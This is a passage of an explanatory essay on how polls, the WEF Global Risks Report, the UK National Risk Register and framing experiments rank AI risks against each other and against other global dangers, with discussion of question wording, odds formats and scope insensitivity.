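Individual opinions also change more than the national percentages do. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell only slightly, from 42% to 39%, but many people changed their answers, some becoming more optimistic and others more pessimistic. The correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else.

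Every poll described so far sampled Americans, and there is no reason to expect the same ranking in countries with different job protection, energy prices or experience of surveillance. Anthropic interviewed 81,000 users of its Claude models around the world, and job loss and cognitive dependency were again among the top fears, which suggests these fears aren't limited to the United States. But people who choose to use Claude and agree to an interview about it don't represent any country's population, and the sample leaves out almost everyone who avoids AI because it worries them.

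## Where leaders and governments place AI among other risks

Opinion polls and specialist panels mostly compare AI risks with each other, but leaders and officials also have to compare AI with war, floods and recessions. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), about 1,300 people from business, universities, governments and other organisations compared 33 global risks. The Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, has based these reports on its own survey for two decades.

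"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked eighth for 2026, 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten. Respondents were answering two different questions, so the ranks don't form a single forecast. Few can have believed that AI would be a leading danger this year, drop almost to the bottom of the list by 2028, and then become one of the world's worst risks. The list also has separate headings for some of AI's best-known harms.

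### One pick or an average rating

The Forum asked each respondent to pick the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which countries use tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against each other, came first with 18%. Another 4%, roughly 50 people, picked AI. For the two longer periods, respondents rated the severity of the risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged their scores.

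The World Economic Forum explains the difference in an appendix, but its methodology overview describes the results for all three periods as severity. Readers who skip the appendix could easily mistake the results for a single series.

| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Extreme weather | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
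| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |
| Unemployment or lack of economic opportunity | 11th | 13th | 14th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd | 28th | 20th |

A hypothetical survey of 100 people shows how much the format can matter. Five people are alarmed about AI, so they rate it 7 and pick it as the most likely crisis. The other 95 rate it 3 and pick something else. AI gets 5% of the picks, about the same share as the risk that ranked sixth in the Forum's survey. But its average rating is only 3.2, barely above the 3.0 it would get if everyone rated it 3.

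Suppose all 100 people also rate inflation 4, but each of them thinks some other crisis is more likely. Inflation then ranks above AI on severity but gets no picks. In the Forum's real results, inflation likewise ranked nine places above AI for severity over two years, but only about 1% of respondents picked it for 2026.

When each person picks only one risk, a few people can also change a risk's rank by many places. AI, in eighth place, was about two percentage points, or some 26 people, ahead of debt, in 17th. Of the 1,302 people who picked a risk, 197 never rated the severity of any.

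The two questions differ in substance as well as format, since the pick is mainly about likelihood and the ratings are about severity.

Only the 30th and fifth places are therefore directly comparable, and even they are hard to interpret. The Forum asked for each risk's "likely impact (severity)", and some respondents may have included likelihood in their ratings while others left it out. AI's low rating for the next two years could mean that respondents thought its failures would be mild, or that they didn't expect many by 2028.

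AI's rise of 25 places, the largest of any risk, makes the change in its score look bigger than it was. A chart in the report shows all 33 average scores between about 2.5 and 6, so neighbouring risks are only about a tenth of a point apart on average, and a modest increase can move a risk past many others. Biodiversity loss rose 24 places, one fewer than AI, even though its severity score increased more. A risk's rank also changes when the scores of other risks change. Geoeconomic confrontation, the only risk that respondents expected to become less severe, fell from first to 19th.

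AI's fifth place over ten years is better evidence of widespread concern than its eighth place for 2026. The 2026 ranking counts each respondent's single pick, so a risk can reach the top ten if 5% of respondents choose it. The ten-year ranking averages severity ratings, and 5% of respondents can't raise an average that far by themselves. The Forum could separate the effect of the question format from the effect of the time period by also asking respondents to rate severity for the current year.

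### Harms listed under other names

The World Economic Forum lists misinformation and cyber insecurity separately from AI, although AI contributes to both. A bank executive who expects fake videos to disrupt an election next year could therefore rate misinformation 7 and AI 3 without contradicting herself. In its chapter on conflicts over values, the Forum discusses deepfakes as part of misinformation and warns that AI could make false content more personal and persuasive.

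Other harms from AI could also fall under different headings. Unemployment, surveillance, armed conflict and the concentration of technology all have their own entries, and all four rank above AI over the next two years. AI's 30th place may therefore reflect only the harms that respondents didn't count elsewhere. Some may have left fake videos and cyberattacks out of their AI rating, while others may have counted them twice.

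The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. One is this overlap, and the other is that respondents see AI's harms as still relatively distant. If the overlap is responsible, leaders may already be very worried about what AI will do by 2028, whereas the second explanation implies that they aren't.

Nobody can tell from the published averages how AI would rank if its part in misinformation were counted, because the misinformation rating also covers propaganda that people write without AI. The Forum asks which risks are likely to trigger others, but it uses the answers to map the connections between risks and doesn't adjust the severity rankings.

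The history of misinformation's rank suggests that AI may have affected it. According to *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks*, an article from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, misinformation wasn't in the top ten for either period in the 2023 edition. It then ranked first for the two-year period in 2024 and 2025, and second in 2026. Its rise followed the release of ChatGPT, but many countries also held national elections in 2024, which gave leaders another reason to worry about false information.

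Overlap is less of a problem for the most extreme harms. An AI system that escaped human control wouldn't fit easily under misinformation or cyber insecurity, so people who fear this would probably count it under AI. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2034*, a chapter of the 2024 edition, said AI's rise over ten years probably reflected risks that could be "systemic or even existential". This interpretation is plausible, but respondents didn't rate those risks separately. A manager worried about mass unemployment might have given AI the same score as a researcher worried about extinction.

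### Three editions of the survey

The long-term concern about AI predates 2026. In the 2024 edition, AI ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten. It was sixth over ten years again in 2025 and rose to fifth in 2026. The National's *Threat of state-based arms conflict dominates World Economic Forum's 2025 Global Risks* (2025) describes the same pattern for 2025, with AI low on the list of worries but among the risks that climbed most over the longer period.

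A change of one place doesn't establish a trend, especially since the sample changes each year. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) used the views of 1,490 experts. The survey had 909 usable responses the next year and 1,302 the year after that. But the gap between AI's two-year and ten-year ranks persists across all three editions.

The current-year results don't go back as far. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Perception Survey 2023-2024*, respondents could pick up to five risks for 2024 from a separate list of 20. One option, "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", combined two risks that the later survey separates. With five picks, people could also choose AI without giving up their main worry. Comparing that result with AI's 4% in 2026 would therefore be a poor way to measure any change in opinion.

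The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) introduced the current survey format, in which each respondent picks one risk from a list of 33. AI was outside the top ten that year and entered it in 2026. Since the format was the same in both years, this may reflect a real increase in concern about AI as an immediate risk. But the increase may have been small, because AI would have missed the top ten in 2026 if its share of responses had been one or two percentage points lower.

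Renaming a risk can also change which harms respondents count under it. In 2025, the Forum renamed "cyber insecurity" as "cyber espionage and warfare" and moved cybercrime into a category for crime. In 2026 it went back to the old name, and crime fell 14 places in the ten-year ranking, more than any other risk. Some respondents may have started counting cybercrime as cyber insecurity again. If so, AI-enabled fraud could have moved between categories even if respondents thought it was as severe as before.

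### Whose priorities the Forum measures

Business supplied 38% of the 2026 respondents, academia 24%, and government only 10%, or 124 people. The Forum gives every respondent equal weight, so business has about four times as much influence on the ranking as government. The groups broadly agreed about the main two-year risks, but having more government respondents might have changed how some of the others ranked.

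Few of the Forum's respondents are likely to be AI specialists. Saeri and colleagues let their experts rate only the AI risks they said they knew about, while the Forum presents all 33 global risks to everybody. Someone who knows a great deal about bond markets may therefore rate AI while knowing very little about machine learning. This makes the survey weak evidence about how much harm AI will cause, but it can show whether leaders would put AI ahead of climate change or war, which a panel of AI specialists can't.

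The survey's purpose may also affect the answers. In the report's preface, Forum managing director Saadia Zahidi writes that the report doesn't offer predictions and aims to focus leaders on emerging challenges. Respondents come from the Forum's own network and may know that their answers will help set an agenda. Someone who thinks governments are neglecting AI could therefore give it a high severity score to get it discussed, even if they expect other risks to do more damage.

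When asked about technology as a whole, 18% of respondents expected a calm or stable ten years, a better outlook than for most other categories of risk. Yet in the same survey, respondents ranked AI fifth out of 33 risks for the same period. They may expect most technology to be manageable and AI to be the exception, or the word "AI" may prompt more worry than "technology" does.

### How Britain scores its national risks

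The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of an internal security assessment. It is meant to help emergency services, businesses and voluntary groups prepare, a more practical purpose than that of the Forum's survey. The register covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

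Officials first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. They then give that scenario two scores and plot it on a risk matrix:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

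The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy, essential services and the environment. For example, the pandemic scenario, in which up to half the population develops symptoms, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

Government departments assess the risks they are responsible for, as the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes for an earlier edition. Panels from industry, universities, charities and local organisations now review the assessments and can challenge a department's estimate, but the published score is still an official judgement, not an average of independent votes.

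Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, but malicious acts over only two, because malicious threats can change quickly. If an accident and an attack each had a 2% chance of happening in any year, the accident would have about a 10% chance over five years and score 4 for likelihood, while the attack would have about a 4% chance over two years and score 3. A malfunction in an AI system could therefore rank above an equally frequent and harmful attack by criminals using AI.

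### Why AI has no score in the British register

The government divides risks into **acute risks**, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, and **chronic risks**, which gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. It scores acute risks on the matrix but treats the evolving impact of AI as chronic, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. AI's absence from the matrix therefore doesn't mean that officials consider it a minor danger.

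AI is one of 26 long-term problems in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. Officials gathered research, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the problems might affect each other. They did not score the problems, because they thought the usual estimates of probability and impact worked less well for problems that are continuous and affect many systems at once. AI is almost certain to have some effect on jobs, and the dispute is about its size, so the "likelihood" of that effect is hard to define.

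The entry on AI focuses on the most capable models. It covers biased decisions, fraud, convincing disinformation, child sexual abuse material and job losses, and mentions a possible arms race between countries as a longer-term uncertainty. The analysis also has separate entries for cyber security, disinformation, fraud and the dominance of global technology companies, so some of these harms appear more than once, as in the Forum's survey.

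AI can still affect the scores for acute risks. At each update, departments must give evidence of how chronic risks make emergencies more likely or more serious. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* links AI to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It says, for example, that the most advanced AI might help somebody design a bioweapon. If officials agreed that AI had made a biological attack more likely, they could raise the likelihood score for that risk.

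But the register's wide bands could hide even a large change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raised the two-year chance of a biological attack from 0.3% to 0.9%. The likelihood score would stay at 2, so the matrix would show no effect from AI, though the expected harm from such attacks had tripled.

Emergency planners often care less about a disaster's cause than its consequences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new scenario in the 2026 register, in which destructive malware makes a water company lose control of its systems and recovery could take several months. A hospital without water needs tankers and bottled supplies whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. Listing the emergency by its effects therefore makes sense for planning, but it makes the register a poor guide to how much of the national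 risk comes from AI.

The register's focus on emergencies also limits which AI risks it can cover. When asked about climate tipping points, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the register concentrates on events likely to occur within two to five years (Jarvis 2025, *Climate Change*). Officials who considered human extinction from AI highly unlikely in that period would leave it out before they reached the matrix, even if they thought it the most severe outcome imaginable.

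In February 2026, Jarvis said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register, which covers threats to security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios. The government can therefore take a risk seriously without including it in the national matrix.

### An international assessment without a ranking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by many governments, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It discusses the evidence for each without ranking them by severity. Its expert contributors therefore don't have to agree on how many lost jobs are as bad as one death, or give a precise probability to an event that has never happened.

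This helps people with very different forecasts contribute to the same assessment. But a minister who can fund only one new programme still has to compare the risks, and the amount of evidence is a poor substitute for a ranking because the most extreme harms tend to have the least evidence.

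## Experiments on framing, wording and scale

Surveys of different groups can't easily show why the groups rank AI risks differently, because the questions usually differ too. Experimenters avoid this problem by dividing one sample at random, giving each part a different text or question, and comparing the answers. If the parts are large enough, a clear difference must come from what people read. A **framing effect** is a change in answers caused by how a question is presented rather than by new facts.

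The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of catastrophic risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format in which it asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. But reading headlines about AI ending humanity doesn't seem to make people take AI's present harms less seriously, though many expected it would.

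### Headlines about extinction

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms includes a prediction that people who hear about one danger will care less about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all three before collecting the data.

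One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

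Participants then answered three kinds of question about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits:

- *Capability*: how likely is it that AI will cause this, or be capable of causing it?
- *Likelihood*: how likely is it to happen within the next ten years?
- *Impact*: how significant would it be if it did happen?

The impact question comes closest to measuring severity in the strict sense. Hoes and Gilardi added it and the likelihood question in the second experiment, after realising that the capability question might mix impact with likelihood.

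These are the average changes among people who read the extinction headlines:

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

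After a correction for the number of tests, only the first row and the February figure in the second row are statistically significant. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold three or four of them would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

The extinction headlines therefore made AI seem somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, and some evidence suggests they also made it seem more capable of ordinary harm. Even the first effect depends a little on the scale. When participants in June answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after the correction.

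The best evidence for distraction is the fall in the last row. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the 0.05 cut-off for significance (*p* = 0.051), which is not enough reason to dismiss it. But the larger June experiment, with 4,800 people, found a slight rise. Its margin of error, calculated from the published *p*-value, makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

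Participants in every group thought that immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential risks include human extinction. The rating scale may partly explain this, because someone who has already given mass unemployment an 8 can give extinction at most a 10.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary for the public, says that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. That wording goes a little beyond the three main measures, which are about likelihood and impact, not worry.

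The experiments also leave out much of what critics mean by distraction. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas the public has had years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk as highly as they liked, while parliaments with limited time and foundations with fixed budgets have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts that the findings are evidence against distraction in individual minds but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It discusses them alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

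Arvind Narayanan, who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology, welcomed the paper and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He didn't think the political version of the argument had held up either, because campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order. This is one observer's judgement about a few years of politics, but it addresses the part of the argument that an online survey using headlines can't test.

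### Messages that make people want to act

Campaigners care more about whether people will act on a risk than about how they rate it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

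The study used **maximum difference scaling**. Each respondent saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw a typical message three or four times, alongside different messages. These repeated choices distinguish between items that people would all rate "very important" on an ordinary scale.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says that existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

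With only three messages on each theme, one badly chosen sentence can lower a whole theme's score. This happened to mental health, where one message had a user describing AI as a good therapist that had made them doubt what was real. People picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. The same problem may have lowered the score for extinction, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

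Willingness to act differs from a judgement of severity, because somebody may believe that extinction would be incomparably worse than losing a job and still doubt that a petition would prevent it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also described a catastrophe but did better, which suggests that the size of the harm isn't what puts people off. However, the researchers think worries about global security at the time raised those scores.

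The scores are also relative. They show that a message about jobs does better than one about extinction, but not whether either would lead anyone to write a letter. The researchers' own focus groups give a reason for doubt, since participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. A firmer test would send different messages to random parts of a mailing list and count the signatures.

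Trippenbach and colleagues openly want a public movement for AI regulation, and they take the danger of extinction seriously. They advise mobilising people over jobs and children, then pushing for measures such as independent audits and safety tests before release, which might also reduce catastrophic risks. They call this route plausible but not guaranteed, because a campaign about chatbots and children could lead only to an age limit.

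The researchers also offer three reasons why talk of extinction fails to move people: they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test can't confirm or distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI.

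### Percentages, odds and words

Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. It first asked for percentages, and the median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI, close to those of the tournament's specialists.

In a follow-up survey, the Institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

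| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No new fact about AI could have justified a change of that size. Most likely, many people have no number in mind, only a feeling that extinction is possible but very unlikely, and they use the form's scale or examples to turn that feeling into a number. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% looks low, and anything below 1% requires a decimal. But 1 in 50 looks very high next to odds of 1 in 10 million of becoming president.

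The Institute introduced the odds and the examples together, so their separate effects are unknown. A list with several tiny probabilities might lower people's answers even if they answered in percentages. Researchers could separate the effects by giving one group the lightning and president examples as percentages, and another group odds with everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a six.

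Odds also confuse people. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites research in which almost 30% of German and American participants could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. A fifth could not pick the largest of 1%, 5% and 10%. In a "1 in X" question, a bigger number means a smaller risk, so some respondents who were very afraid of extinction may have typed a very large number to express that fear. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, but says frequencies may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1% and suggests giving people both.

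The same guide reports that readers generally find a risk of 5% less alarming than one of 1 in 20. That may help explain the direction of the shift. If 1 in 1,000 feels much larger than 0.1%, somebody who wants to express a small risk will have to choose much longer odds than the percentage they would otherwise give.

It isn't clear how much this affects specialists. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. Writing in a personal capacity, they expected a weaker effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom already had views on the subject. That is reasonable, but a much weaker effect could still be large. If the change of format reduced the specialists' 3% estimate for extinction from AI by a factor only a thousandth as large as the public's, it would fall to 1 in 20,000.

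Asking for odds instead of percentages changed the public's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of more than half a million but hardly changed AI's share of the total. The median for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that such surveys are better at showing which dangers people think are larger than how large people think they are.

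Answers in words give yet another impression. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports two surveys of Americans. In the earlier one, an estimated 66% of the population thought it "not at all likely" that AI would cause human extinction. In the later one, which asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%. If opinion hadn't changed in between, at least one American in six would have called extinction "not at all likely" and also given it a chance of 15% or more. (Half of them gave 15% or more, and only 34% thought it likely at all.)

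A writer can therefore quote the 66% as evidence that the public dismisses extinction, or the 15% as evidence that it is terrified. Even estimates given as percentages differ from one another, since the median among the Institute's college graduates was 2% for the same event and deadline.

### Listing the parts of a risk

People tend to think an event is more probable when somebody lists the ways it could happen. Psychologists call this **unpacking**. In an example Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described in 1994, they asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths.

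The usual explanation is that people judge a probability partly by how easily examples come to mind. The phrase "natural causes" brings few to mind, and a list supplies them. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples can make the whole category seem less likely, presumably because people then think about those examples instead of more typical ones.

If the effect carries over to AI, asking separately about AI-designed viruses, cyberattacks on power grids, accidental war and loss of control will produce a larger total than asking about "an AI catastrophe". There is a hint of this in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where respondents gave extinction through loss of control a higher median probability than extinction through AI in general.

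Splitting a hazard into many entries lowers the rank of each, but mentioning several examples in one entry may raise its rank, because the examples give respondents more to think of. A survey could make weapons look worse than loss of control by describing weapons with four vivid examples and loss of control with an abstract phrase. Survey designers can guard against this by giving every entry about the same number of examples and by checking whether the ranking changes when they remove the examples.

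### Is extinction worse than losing 80% of humanity?

Derek Parfit predicted that most people would see a bigger gap between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford to make a similar comparison.

Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction **uniquely bad**.

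Different groups saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people could no longer have children. In a third, people read a reminder to think about the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the last, they also read that this future would be better than today in every way, without war, crime or depression.

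| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | |
| A long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people. Their answer is also easy to defend if only the victims count, since the first gap contains four times as many deaths as the second. The zebras and the sterility support the idea that people were thinking about those deaths. When the victims weren't human, or when nobody was killed, more people noticed what was special about the end of a species. (In the American sample, the difference between sterility and the basic version was too small to be statistically significant.)

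The effect of the reminder is more surprising, because people already know that an extinct species doesn't recover. Yet in both countries, the reminder more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The promise of a very good future gave participants new information, at least within the exercise, and raised the share by another 27 points in both countries. This suggests that people disagree about how bad extinction would be partly because they disagree about facts, such as what the future would be like, and not only about values. But this version also told participants that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, which may alone have changed some of their answers.

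The percentages leave out participants who ranked the three outcomes differently. These participants made up a third of the Oxford students who saw no extra text, and including them lowers that group's figure from 37% to 24%. Some of the excluded participants may not think extinction is the worst outcome. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that 69% of Americans thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 25% thought it would be neither good nor bad, and 6.5% thought it would be good.

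In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concludes that lay views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people haven't thought much about the subject. But people who work on reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad whether or not they got any extra text. They may have reached that view by thinking about the question for longer, or chosen the work because they already held it.

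These judgements matter for any list that compares extinction with other AI risks, because a short reminder in the questionnaire can change how far above the others a respondent ranks extinction. None of the versions mentioned AI, though, and people might judge extinction differently if machines replaced humanity than if a disease wiped it out.

### More victims, nearly the same answer

**Scope insensitivity** means responding to a problem in much the same way however large it is. In the best-known example, a survey published in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group was told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

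One interpretation is that people picture a single bird covered in oil and pay for the feeling it gives them. Critics blamed the survey. It also told people what share of all birds each number represented, from "much less than 1%" to about 2%, and anyone who noticed those percentages could reasonably have treated all three problems as small. The researchers had also recruited people in shopping malls instead of interviewing a representative sample. When the economist Richard Carson reviewed the research in 1997, he found that in most studies people did offer more money for larger benefits. But they seldom offered ten times as much for ten times the benefit, and critics and defenders still disagree about whether they should.

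Coleman and colleagues came close to testing scope in an experiment about human extinction. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Half of them had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million.

People who hadn't thought about the city gave a median threshold of 20% for extinction. Those who had thought about it gave 9.5%, apparently because the comparison made extinction look larger. The thresholds for the city and for extinction would have been much further apart if people had set them in proportion to the number of victims. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city, so a person who would make the city the top priority at a 10% risk would do the same for extinction at a risk of about 1 in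 80,000. One reason not to reason in proportion is that a top priority pushes aside everything else that governments do. Still, a threshold of nearly one in ten for the death of everybody is hard to explain unless death tolls of this size all feel much the same.

Lowering the threshold didn't change people's priorities. Participants also said how they would divide limited resources between reducing the risk of extinction and addressing problems such as health care and homelessness, on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favoured work on extinction. The average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In a further experiment with 568 people, some took a 10-to-15-minute course on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, but this didn't change their priorities either.

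The researchers conclude that people don't mainly base their priorities on the probabilities they report. If that's right, better forecasts of AI risk may change what the public believes without changing what it wants governments to do. Yet a few minutes of reflection in an online survey is a weak treatment, and months of news or a disaster might still change priorities that it doesn't.

Priorities also depend on the format of the question, as the same set of studies shows:

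- When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society.
- When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It beat only transport and car crashes.
- When people weighed extinction against five current issues, the average was slightly in favour of extinction.

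All three results come from Americans on the same online platform. Many people will agree that almost any serious problem is the highest priority if no other problem is listed with it.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a broader account of why some hazards frighten people more than others. In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, he summarised what he called the **psychometric** approach. Researchers ask people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, such as whether the danger is voluntary, new, fatal or easy to control. The ratings overlap a great deal, and a statistical technique called factor analysis can reduce them to two main dimensions:

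- *Dread* combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, and an unfair division of the risks and benefits.
- *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to do their damage.

Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings followed estimates of yearly deaths fairly closely, while the public's ratings were most closely related to how much people dreaded each hazard. People also most wanted governments to regulate the hazards they dreaded.

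Slovic thought that members of the public who rate an uncontrollable technology as riskier than a familiar one with the same death toll may be counting things the death toll leaves out, such as fairness, consent and the chance of something much worse. He thought risk managers should respect these concerns. On this account, part of the difference between public and expert rankings comes from what each group means by "risk".

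The theory predicts that an AI system escaping human control should be near the top of the public's list, because it seems to fit both dimensions. The risk would be new, poorly understood, involuntary, possibly fatal to everyone and uncontrollable by definition. Yet in Anthropic's survey, fear of AI "going rogue" was less common than fear of job loss, dependency and misinformation, all of which have familiar precedents. In the message test, too, jobs came first and extinction last.

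The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Slovic's participants compared hazards that everybody agreed were real, such as pesticides and motorcycles, whereas many people doubt that a rogue AI system is possible, and this doubt may offset their dread. The questions also differ, so someone who says that rogue AI is the riskiest thing on a list can still report more personal worry about work, because they think about work every day. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on this kind of familiarity when they argue that people respond to harms they can easily imagine.

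The psychometric findings are correlations, so people may dread a technology because they think it is dangerous, rather than the reverse. A third factor, such as distrust of the companies involved, could also produce both ratings. Many of the strongest correlations are between hazards' average scores, which can be closely related even when individuals vary widely. For example, two people may agree that nuclear power is more dreadful than skiing and still disagree completely about how risky either is.

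Experimenters could test fairly directly whether dread drives the perceived risk of AI. They could describe the same system failure, with the same number of deaths, to two groups, telling one that engineers can switch the system off and the other that they can't. Half of each group would also be told that similar failures have happened before. People should rate the failure without an off switch as riskier if dread drives perceived risk, and the failure with precedents as riskier if they mainly fear what they can picture.

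## What records of actual harm can and cannot show

A count of past events doesn't depend on survey wording, but it does depend on which events people noticed, reported and recorded. In the best-known database of AI incidents, fraud is the largest category of recent entries, and harm to jobs and pay is among the smallest. Scams are easier to record because they usually have a victim, a date and perhaps a police report, while a worker who never gets an interview may not know that software rejected her.

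The records contain nothing close to a million deaths from AI, but this is much weaker evidence about the chance of a future catastrophe than it seems.

### How an event becomes a record

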